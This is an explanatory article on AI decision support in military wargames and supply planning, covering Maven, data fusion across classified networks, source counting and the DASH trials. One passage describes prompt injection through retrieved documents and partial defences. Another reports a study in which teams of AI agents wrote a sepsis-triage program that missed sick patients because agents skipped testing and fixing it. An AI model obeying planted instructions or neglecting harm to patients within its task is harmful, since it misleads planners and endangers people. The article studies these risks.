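# AI decision support in military wargames and logistics planning: reliability, adaptation during exercises and human oversight

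## Wargames, supply planning and the role of AI decision support

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people, software or both make decisions for opposing sides and see simulated consequences. Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, devised the modern form in the 1820s, and most armed forces have since used wargames to train officers and to test plans before carrying them out. Such planning is closely tied to sustainment, which means keeping forces supplied, fuelled, repaired, transported and medically supported. In the past few years armed forces have brought AI into both wargaming and sustainment planning. The software drafts plans, plays the enemy, judges the results of moves and forecasts how much fuel or ammunition a force will need. It is a type of AI decision-support system, which uses AI to gather data and offer information, forecasts or options to human decision-makers.

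### What a wargame is for

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes three uses of wargames. Education and training games let people practise in a setting where failure has no real consequences. Planning games test a plan for a particular event and look for risks that its writers missed. Executive decision-making games inform choices such as how to structure a force or whether a new technology is valuable. One game can serve several purposes, but the handbook repeats advice that Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College gave in 1966 that designers do better to pick one main purpose, either giving commanders experience of making decisions or giving them information for decisions.

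In an early British example, the outcome depended on logistics. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game simulating a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 transports were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, too long to save France. The result led the British to rework their plans for mobilisation and the crossing.

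Staff can check a wargame's finding that there are too few ships by counting ships, but a finding about how an enemy would behave is much harder to check. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, published by NATO Allied Command Transformation, warns against treating any game as a prediction. No two games run alike because people make the decisions, and a game's insights need further analysis before anyone draws conclusions.

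NATO's handbook also reserves the word "wargame" for games with human players. If an automated system makes all the decisions, NATO counts the event as simulation-assisted analysis. Writers on AI tend to use the word more loosely, so readers of their results have to check whether the players were human.

### How a turn runs

The course-of-action wargame is probably the most common type in British defence, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. A course of action is one candidate plan for reaching a commander's objective. It states who does what, where, when and with which resources. In the wargame, the staff plays the plan through against an enemy. By convention, Blue is one's own side and Red is the enemy.

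Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, a teaching module for American officers, divides each turn into action, reaction and counteraction. If Blue sends a brigade across a river, for example, Red's players might react by destroying the bridge behind it, while other players describe how the local population responds. Blue then counteracts, perhaps by bringing up a floating bridge and rationing fuel on the far bank until the bridge is ready. Blue moves twice because the game is meant to test and refine Blue's plan, and Red's plan matters only for the problems it creates for Blue's. During the game, the staff note the points at which the commander will face a decision, how long each step takes and what extra equipment the plan needs. In the river example, they might add a bridging unit to the plan and move a fuel convoy earlier.

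In wargaming, adjudication means deciding what happens when the two sides meet. An umpire can decide from experience, or the game can use fixed rules and data. Many games combine these methods, so the umpire may overrule the result that the rules give. In some games, the players agree on a likely outcome.

### From a commander's objective to a supply plan

Western armies follow a fairly standard planning process around the wargame. A higher headquarters gives the commander a mission, and the commander tells the staff what the force must achieve and by when. The staff work out which tasks this implies, which forces they have and what limits apply, then write several courses of action. For each one, logistics officers estimate how much fuel, ammunition, transport, repair and medical care it would need, and plan where the stocks will come from and by which routes. If the trucks cannot carry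 enough, the staff change or drop that course of action. They wargame the remaining options, compare them and recommend one. The commander then chooses, and the staff write the orders. Until the commander chooses, the work of the staff and any software is advice, and the commander remains responsible for the choice.

Staffs rarely have time to do all of this properly, which explains much of the appeal of faster tools. According to an analysis published by CIMSEC, a forum for writing on maritime security, American joint doctrine calls for planners to test each course of action against both the enemy's most likely response and the most dangerous one, so even three options require six wargames. In practice a combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport, manages one wargame at best, usually of the commander's favourite option.

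However, a wargame can sometimes be prepared quickly without a computer. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Pentagon's Joint Staff approached the designer Mark Herman at 10 a.m. By 3 p.m. he had adapted a commercial board game about the Gulf, and play had begun. Herman could work this fast because the existing game was suitable and already included most of the modelling.

Coordination takes up much of the time in planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe how US forces plan a day of air missions. Planners match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft that can deliver it, and the aircraft to a qualified crew, escorts, radio frequencies and tankers for refuelling. A late change to one mission can force changes to the others. The cycle takes 72 hours,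 as it has since the Vietnam War, and planners lock the target list 36 hours before the missions begin. One of the report's authors watched General Tommy Franks grow repeatedly frustrated with the delay during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Beyond Targeting* projects that software could cut one stage, the allocation of aircraft to missions, from between 12 and 18 hours to a few hours including human review, but nobody has yet built the system it describes.

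### Six functions of a decision-support system

The literature has no agreed definition of an AI decision-support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose defining one by its functions, drawing mainly on their study of the Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known system of this kind. Under their definition, a system must perform all six functions below.

| Function | What the software does | Example from logistics |
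|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps a single knowledge base current | Units' fuel and ammunition reports flow in alongside weather reports and orders |
| Generate | Produces information suited to one user's job | A planner receives a list of the units most likely to run short, with options for resupplying them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A supply officer sets up a screen showing the days of fuel left in each battalion |
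| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow from a decision | The software keeps an ammunition order in draft, ready for a commander to review and send |
| Share | Passes some or all of the knowledge base to other authorised users | A forward depot on a weak radio link receives the most urgent stock figures first |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | New stock data goes straight into a logistics-planning program and sets off a fresh plan |

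Some of these examples do not describe software in service. The draft ammunition order comes from the authors' proposal to extend Maven to resupplying artillery units. The examples for enabling and sharing apply the authors' general descriptions to supply work.

The definition is strict enough to exclude a chatbot that drafts a supply plan from pasted text, although many people would call that decision support too. Much of the work it describes comes before the decision. Ingesting data, generating options and arranging displays all shape what a commander sees, so a commander who makes every final choice may still be choosing among options that software selected.

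### Language models, simulation and optimisation

AI decision support systems use several technologies. The newest is the language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, so it can draft plans or judge moves. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights stay fixed until someone trains the model further or replaces it.

A language model can take into account only as much text at once as fits in its context window, which has to hold the question, any documents supplied with it and the conversation so far. This morning's stock report was not in the training data, so the model can use it only if the report is in the window. Retrieval software automatically looks up relevant documents or records when a question is asked and adds them to the window. The added text can change the model's answer without changing its weights.

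An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent asked to resupply a battalion might query a stock database, call a route planner, get a result showing that a road is closed, request another route and then draft the convoy order. Maven has features of both kinds. Palantir, which builds Maven, describes one tool that works on documents users upload and another that provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

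Two older methods, physics-based simulation and mathematical optimisation, work differently. A physics-based simulation uses stated equations to calculate how modelled objects behave, such as how far an aircraft can fly with a given load of fuel. It gives the same result whenever it is run with the same inputs and the same random numbers. Mathematical optimisation searches for the best plan within stated limits. In a simple supply problem, let x(i,j) be the tonnes sent from depot i to unit j and c(i,j) the cost of moving each tonne. The software chooses the values of x that minimise the total of c(i,j) × x(i,j) over all pairs, while ensuring that no depot sends more than it holds and every unit receives what it needs. For a problem of this form, the resulting plan is provably the cheapest if the figures are right.

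A language model given the same problem writes a plan that reads well, but nothing built into the model guarantees that the depots hold enough. It is better at the parts that are hard to express as equations, such as reading a commander's written intent or explaining a trade-off. An agent can combine the methods by passing the arithmetic to an optimiser. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco rely heavily on the older tools. Their proposals for resupply and air planning depend on the kind of scheduling software that parcel companies use, and they use language models for narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of documents for release to partner nations.

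An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In US government statements since then, the phrase can refer to any AI, including a modest forecasting tool, and does not imply superhuman ability.

### How far Maven has spread

AI decision support can move quickly from trial to routine use, as the Maven Smart System did. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose and processed targets, and that 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of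 2003.

That comparison is now the standard example used to promote military AI, but it concerns only targeting. Nobody has shown a similar reduction in staff for supply planning, where the CSET paper presents it as a goal. The comparison is also between a corps in training and a headquarters at war. The assessment that CSIS quotes rests on the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which a cell of roughly 20 matched the performance of the 2003 cell. The exercises are good evidence that the software removed a great deal of manual work, but weaker evidence of how a cell that small would hold up over months of fighting.

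In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users (Vincent 2025, DefenseScoop). That was more than double the total in January. CSIS later estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. For the 2027 financial year the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management system, the Joint Fires Network.

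The Marine Corps planned to use Maven throughout its exercise cycle, including at Balikatan 2025 in the Philippines, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The US Army is also adding Maven to its training and education, as Stenson (2026) reported in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

AI decision support is coming to logistics later. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described work to add supply chains, force readiness and budgets to Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The war with Iran earlier that year had shown that planners lacked a good way to weigh operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Maven had by then helped US forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession, which uses up ammunition faster.

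### Other countries

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with security accreditation for classified networks and authorisation for exercises as well as missions (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Several European members will therefore encounter the same American-built software in allied headquarters, whatever systems they use nationally.

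France has made supply a main focus of some large exercises. The fourth phase of ORION 23 tested whether a support group could continuously keep a division supplied, repaired and medically supported, and the air force's Topaze exercises have brought in industry to practise repairs under degraded conditions. Delaporte (2026) argues in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* that conversational AI could help staffs in such exercises see how much fuel, time and spare parts a tactical choice will require. For France this is still mostly a proposal, and the working experiments Delaporte cites are American.

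Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also point to Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with decision support at the strategic and tactical levels. These systems differ considerably, but all combine intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting. They are evidence that several armed forces now trust software to assemble the information officers act on, but they provide little evidence of how well it plans campaigns or keeps forces supplied.

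## Combining classified and open-source data

AI decision-support systems depend on data fusion, which combines reports from different sources into one estimate of the situation. Some of those reports are classified, such as a patrol's radio messages or a drone's sensor readings. Others are open-source, meaning publicly or commercially available, such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. Planners want both, because a resident with a phone may photograph a damaged bridge hours before any drone flies over it. However, access to the classified material is restricted, and anyone, including the enemy, can write the public material.

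### From a report to an answer

In an invented exercise, Blue plans to send fuel trucks over a road bridge in the town of Arden. At 06:10 a patrol radios that the bridge has been hit and cannot carry trucks. Later that morning a resident posts a photograph of a broken bridge, and a local news site runs a story about it.

The system first takes in the stock table, the patrol's message and the news story. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list social media, commercial feeds and military chat as inputs to such a system, along with sensor data, intelligence reports and orders. Software can read the table directly, but the message and the story are free text, so a language model or a simpler program has to pick out the place, the time and the claim. There is too much material for people to do this by hand. In a US Army exercise described by West Point's Modern War Institute, the organisers deliberately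 chose a flow of posts, articles and messages too large for even a large team of analysts to read.

Next, the software matches each report to something it already has on file. The patrol gave map coordinates, so the software links its message to the road bridge. The news story mentions only "the bridge at Arden", which could also mean the town's railway bridge. The software compares names, positions and descriptions and picks the most likely match.

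The system then records the source, when someone saw the damage, when they reported it and when the system received the report. It needs all three times because the resident's photograph, for example, might be a year old even though the post is new. The record should also show whether the claim is an observation or somebody's conclusion. The U.S. Army sustainment paper *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data* proposes using the word "data" only for what staff pull from a system of record, the official database for a given kind of fact. Anything that a tool such as Maven or Excel works out from that data would count as information. A rule like this makes it harder for a system's own inferences to be stored as facts.

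All of this goes into a shared knowledge base. The next morning a planner asks whether fuel trucks can take the eastern route. Retrieval software ranks the matching records and gives the model only the top few. Its answer is that the Arden bridge is impassable, and a well-built system shows the source and time of each report so that the planner can open the originals. Records that rank too low or never entered the system have no effect on the answer. If an engineer noted at 15:00 that a floating bridge was open, but the note is only in a slide on a laptop, the trucks will take a longer route.

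In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents choose which sources to query and so determine what information they work from. A planner checking an agent's answer therefore needs to know which sources the agent skipped as well as which it used.

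### Separate networks and access rights

Armed forces keep classified data on separate networks. In the Arden case, the patrol's report might be on a secret network, while the photograph is on the public internet. The Pentagon uses numbered impact levels for cloud services. Level 5 covers sensitive government information that is not classified. Level 6 covers information up to secret, and Level 7 supports highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) noted that Level 7 is only a semi-official term.

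Data moves between networks through controlled transfers. When a photograph is moved up to a secret network, the main risk is that it carries malicious software. When anything is moved down, a person or an automatic filter has to check that it contains no secrets. Some links use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Filters are good at checking file formats and security markings, but much less able to recognise when an innocent-looking sentence reveals something secret, and human reviewers are slow. As a result, the most complete information exists only on the most restricted networks. A truck company working on an unclassified system may see a news story but not a patrol's report.

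Users of the same network have different access rights. To see a document, a person needs the right clearance and a need to know, meaning a job-related reason. The retrieval system has to apply these rules before it passes any text to the model. Telling the model not to repeat a classified passage in its context window is weak protection, because the model may paraphrase the passage or give an answer influenced by it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include this kind of filtering in their sharing function, which would redact or withhold material according to classification, need to know and the rules on release to foreign partners. Two officers can therefore ask the same question and get different answers, both correct given what each may see. A wargame needs the same separation between Blue's and Red's players so that the software doesn't leak one side's plan to the other.

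### When harmless items add up to a secret

Access checks work on one record at a time, but records that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. This is known as the aggregation problem. For example, one record might show extra fuel going to an airfield, another cancelled leave and a third a booking for tanker aircraft. Together they may give away the date of an operation. Decision-support software is designed to make such connections, so it can reveal a secret to a user who was allowed to see every input.

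Security staff can classify a collection of data more highly than its parts, or have software watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Neither fully solves the problem, because nobody can list every sensitive combination in advance, and marking everything secret as a precaution would keep the data from planners who need it.

The Pentagon already struggles to label single documents correctly. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force, with a first small deployment due within six months. If the pilot works, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports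 that an earlier notice to industry described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling and help information reach coalition partners. He also warned that errors could spread faster, and that an adversary could piece together sensitive information from separately declassified fragments. Faster declassification therefore increases the second risk even if the software labels every document correctly.

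### Retrieving secrets or training on them

Developers can either train a model on classified records or let it read them when someone asks a question. The choice affects security and how people can later check an answer.

| | Retrieving records | Training on records |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret is | In the database, and briefly in the context window | In the model's weights, mixed with everything else it learned |
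| Control of access | Software can check each user against each record | Anyone allowed to use the model may be able to draw the secret out |
| Correcting an error | Staff edit or delete the record | Developers usually have to retrain or replace the model |
| Checking an answer | The user can open the source | The answer may have no identifiable source |
| Best use | Current facts, such as this morning's fuel stocks | Specialist language and patterns across many past cases |

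Retrieval therefore suits supply planning better, while training has more to offer where a general model lacks military knowledge.

The Pentagon used retrieval first. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that commercial models were already answering questions in classified settings, including in the analysis of targets in Iran, and that officials were discussing training as a further step. Under the plan, a copy of a model would be paired with classified data in a secure data centre, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The department would own the data, and company staff with clearances might see it in rare cases. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that officials intended to test the approach first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.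 Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thought the main danger was that staff could get information above their clearance if everyone in the department used the same model, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each clearance level, but this would cost more and would still not enforce need-to-know limits.

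More public information is available about suppliers than about data. In July 2025, the Pentagon selected Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Other companies provide the secure infrastructure that a model needs. Under a 2024 deal, Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the platforms and cloud services hosting one commercial model on classified systems, according to Fortune (2026). On 1 May 2026, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on Level 6 and Level 7 networks (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*).

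Anthropic was missing from that list because it had insisted on contract limits covering mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, which the department rejected. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models by September and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Service members also use versions of ChatGPT and Grok on the unclassified platform GenAI.mil, which has clearance up to Level 5. According to Fortune (2026), the military version of ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment and does not train on it, but that assurance applies only to this product on this platform, not to the classified networks. In July, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*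 that the department had published no meaningful information about contractual safeguards or how it uses the tools.

### Counting sources

In the Arden case, three reports agree that the bridge is down. How much confidence they justify depends on whether they are independent, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

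odds after a report = odds before it × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how much likelier the report is if the claim is true.

Suppose the staff initially put the chance that a bridge is impassable at 20%, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A patrol then reports that the bridge is impassable. This report is four times as likely if the bridge is impassable as if it is passable, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%. A second source then reports the same thing. This report is just as informative and is independent of the first, meaning that, whether or not the bridge is impassable, the first report does not change the likelihood of the second. The odds rise to 1 × 4 = 4, a probability of 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

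Suppose instead that the second report only repeats the first. Someone would have repeated the first report whether or not the bridge was down, so the second has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that the bridge is down stay at 1, which is a probability of 50%.

Reports can also overlap partly, for example when two analysts write separately about the same blurred satellite image. If, given the first report, the second is only twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability that the claim is true is about 67%. The error from treating copies as independent grows quickly with the number of copies. Five reports that all go back to one patrol still justify a probability of only 50%, but treating them as independent gives 99.6%. A sensible commander would send an engineer to look at the bridge at 50%, but would reroute the convoy at 99.6%.

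A language model does not necessarily do this calculation when it reads retrieved passages, and it may describe five matching passages as confirmation from multiple sources. The safeguard is to record where each report originated and group those that share an origin before a person or machine weighs them. This works only as far as people can trace the origins. News sites often copy one another without acknowledgement, and intelligence agencies disguise their informants even in secret reports, so two reports from one person can appear to come from two people. The likelihood ratios used in the calculation are also usually guesses.

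### Stale, mismatched and planted material

A report can be out of date by the time a planner reads it. Systems can show the age of each record and hide or flag old ones, but a single time limit does not suit everything, since a bridge may stand for decades while a fuel figure may be out of date within hours. A record with a new timestamp can also contain an old observation. Delays inside the network also leave planners with old data. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that members of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division found during an exercise that slow data from the Army's intelligence platform was disrupting their targeting. They could not find the cause and spent time investigating when they should have been fighting.

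Wrong matches are harder to notice, because the record looks complete and current. If the software attaches the news story to the road bridge when the journalist meant the railway bridge, the planner seems to have two sources on the road bridge but has only one. Unique identifiers and map coordinates prevent many such errors, and the system can send doubtful matches to a person. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, so the system may never send a mistaken match to the reviewer.

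An adversary can also plant false material in public sources where a system is likely to collect it. If Red would publish a picture of a broken bridge whether or not the bridge was broken, the picture has a likelihood ratio of about 1 under Bayes' rule and should not change anyone's mind, however convincing it looks. Analysts can give more weight to sources with a good record and look for confirmation that the enemy cannot easily influence, such as a patrol's own observation. But an adversary can publish accurate material for months to build a good record, and the staff may not have time to wait for confirmation. Discarding all public material would be safer, but it would also lose genuine evidence, such as a resident's photograph.

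The last failure is particular to language models. Because the user's question and the retrieved documents share one context window, a model cannot always distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. It may therefore follow text in a document that resembles an instruction, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. Developers can mark retrieved text as untrusted and train models to ignore instructions inside it, which reduces the risk without removing it. They can also require a person's approval before the model sends an order or opens another database. This limits the damage from the model's actions, but a planted sentence can still slant a summary, which may be all the person approving sees.

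All these safeguards work better if staff still check for themselves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that staff will check less because they will assume the system has already compared everything with everything else.

### The data that never arrives

For supply planning, the first problem is access to data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that this is the main obstacle to the systems they propose, rather than writing the software, since parcel companies already run programs of the kind required. Much of the information a planner needs about friendly forces is held only by individual units, often in slides and local spreadsheets. In one of their examples, a target requires four cruise missiles, and the software finds two aircraft that can carry two each and two available pilots. Unless the squadron's training records are in the knowledge base, someone still has to call the squadron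 to check whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile.

Their evidence comes from two proposed systems, visits to commands and their own experience, so "bigger obstacle" is an informed judgement, not a measurement. But the Army's actions support it. In April 2026, the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* described a new center that units can call when they cannot connect or manage their data. The center's director compared it to 911. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reported that Army and industry speakers were still discussing in November how AI might move intelligence more quickly between levels of command. The headline said that many units "aren't built to" use more data.

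Data owners are reluctant to share their data because they fear that others will misread it, find mistakes in it or ignore its limits. The people who enter data have little incentive to be careful, which is one source of the errors in stock records. According to the U.S. Army's *Dirty Data*, soldiers who enter working hours in the Army's logistics software rarely use the figures for their own decisions. Even when data arrives, staff may not have learned to use the tools. During an Army exercise described in War on the Rocks, one officer welcomed a new tool but had no time to learn it during operations.

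Orders from Pentagon leaders have not solved this so far. A Pentagon strategy review called for common data standards twenty years ago. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the military has since become much better at sharing intelligence and friendly units' positions, but has made relatively little progress with data on ammunition stocks, trucks, drivers and spare parts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to publish catalogues that list its data at all classification levels and explain how to access it. If units comply, planners will get the records they lack, but the aggregation problem will grow because details once scattered across squadron offices will be searchable together.

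A model also needs access to the data. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil could not connect to the official's inbox. The official also could not build agents on the platform, although the department had announced in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Access may differ among users.

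## Drafting plans and deciding the outcome of wargame turns

Once an AI system has assembled a picture of the situation, staff can use the system to draft courses of action and to decide the outcome of moves in a wargame. One language model can do both jobs, but its plans are easier to check than its rulings. Staff can compare a plan with known quantities such as distances and fuel stocks, but they have no correct answer to compare with a ruling on a battle that never took place.

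### From an objective to a ranked list

Suppose Blue must get 90,000 litres of fuel to a battalion on the far side of Arden by dawn. The staff first give the software the objective and the constraints. Some constraints are numbers, such as the deadline and the count of available trucks, while others are written in the commander's own words. If the commander writes "keep the main road clear for casualties", a language model has to turn this into a rule a program can apply, perhaps a ban on fuel trucks on that road after 22:00. A misreading here will affect every plan that follows, so planners should read the list of constraints before reading any plans.

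The software then generates candidate plans. A search program can work through thousands of combinations of the routes, vehicles and timings it has on file. A language model covers fewer, but it can suggest options that aren't on file, such as borrowing a civilian ferry.

Next, the software checks whether the plan is feasible. Twelve trucks that hold 7,500 litres each can deliver the fuel in one trip. If two are in the workshop, the other ten can carry only 75,000 litres, and the software should reject the plan or add a second trip. The check covers only the limits entered in the database. If the weight limit of the floating bridge at Arden is missing, a plan that overloads the bridge will pass.

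Finally, the software ranks the surviving plans, often by a weighted score. Suppose plan A gets 8 out of 10 for tempo and 5 for sustainability, while plan B gets 6 and 8. If tempo carries 70% of the weight, A wins:

A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1
B: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6

With equal weights, B scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5. Neither plan has changed, so a commander who sees only the top-ranked plan needs to know who chose the weights.

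### Thunderforge and teams of agents

The Pentagon is trying to build a planning system of this kind for whole theatres of war. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for bringing in commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for the system, called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) named Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first users. Defense One (2025) reported that the design combines language models, simulations and wargaming by agents, and is intended for uses including developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre.

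Thunderforge is meant to have several agents criticise the same plan, each checking a different military domain, such as air or sea, for weaknesses that human planners may have missed. IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, described the project as still in its early stages after Indo-Pacific Command tried parts of it in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The command had planned to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Scale AI, a vendor, cites the project in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, but the advertised time saving does not show whether the plans are good.

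Several critics may not catch more mistakes than one. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents in a team may check less than an agent working alone. In one experiment, they asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the experiment showed which goal the agents would sacrifice. The team's manager agent split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of the eight coding agents.

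The teams' programs missed more sick patients than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap. Results from a single agent or a different task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave.

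Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest that the gap arose because teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to attempt a fix when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrinks the estimated gap from 24 points to 4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Social psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, in which each member stays within an assigned task and leaves the whole to somebody else. This pattern explained less of the gap in the news task.

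Srinivasan and colleagues found that the obvious remedies, a group chat and several kinds of review, did not work reliably, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the entire system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one agent responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any module.

War plans divide up in much the same way. An air agent might find enough fuel for the tanker aircraft and a logistics agent enough for the trucks, while neither notices that both have counted the same fuel. The comparison with Thunderforge is loose, because its agents are meant to criticise, whereas most of the agents in the study were meant to build. The study also used only Claude models and civilian tasks. But its safety reviewers were critics too, and they did not solve the problem. A headquarters could easily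 test its own system by planting a double-counted fuel stock in a plan and seeing whether any agent finds it. If none does, the study suggests having one agent check the plan as a whole.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has published figures on how machine-made plans compare with human ones. In 2025 it ran three short trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, several companies and an Air Force coding team built software for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military personnel then tried the tools in simulated combat.

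DASH-1, in April, covered working out which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply, are possible, permitted and desirable in response to a battlefield event. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that battle managers first handled a scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. Decisions took about a seventh of the time with the software, which also produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with the humans'. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the improvement.

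The task in DASH-2, which followed in the summer, was to match weapons to targets. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude told reporters. That is roughly 400 times as many per minute. But he added that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Such errors are more dangerous than absurd ones because only a reviewer who knows the sensors will spot them.

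The official account, U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favourable and put the software's accuracy on par with human performance. Both descriptions can be right, since the human plans may have contained just as many errors. The official account also mentions a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This projection suggests that some failures came from a single missing rule that developers could add.

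Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of each 300 would be faulty. No staff can read 300 plans during a battle, so the output's value depends almost entirely on how well the software discards bad plans before anyone sees them.

In DASH-3, held in September, teams had to generate complete courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. Humans took about 19 minutes, and assessors rated 48% of their options "viable and tactically valid". Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports a figure of 97% for the best AI tool. It also describes the machines as "up to 90% faster" and as finishing in under a minute. These two descriptions do not quite match, since a 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves nearly two minutes.

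Assessors in this trial counted a plan as "viable" if they judged that it could work with the forces available and made tactical sense. Nobody carried the plans out, so the 97% is not a probability of success in battle. It also does not measure how the best tool's plans compared with the human plans that passed. Neither Henley's account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* explains the scoring rules, how many plans the assessors scored or whether they knew which ones came from a machine.

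The figure for the best tool also leaves out the others. Seven teams took part, and picking the winner afterwards favours whichever was lucky. Suppose, for illustration, that all seven tools were equally good, each with an 80% chance of producing a valid plan, and each submitted 20 plans. There would be about an 80% chance that at least one tool scored 90% or more. A fair comparison would set the average tool against the average human crew, or the best tool against the best crew.

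The winning tool also had human help. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, told Breaking Defense that its developers had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, and military data is rarely that clean when it arrives, as the Army's trouble with stock records shows.

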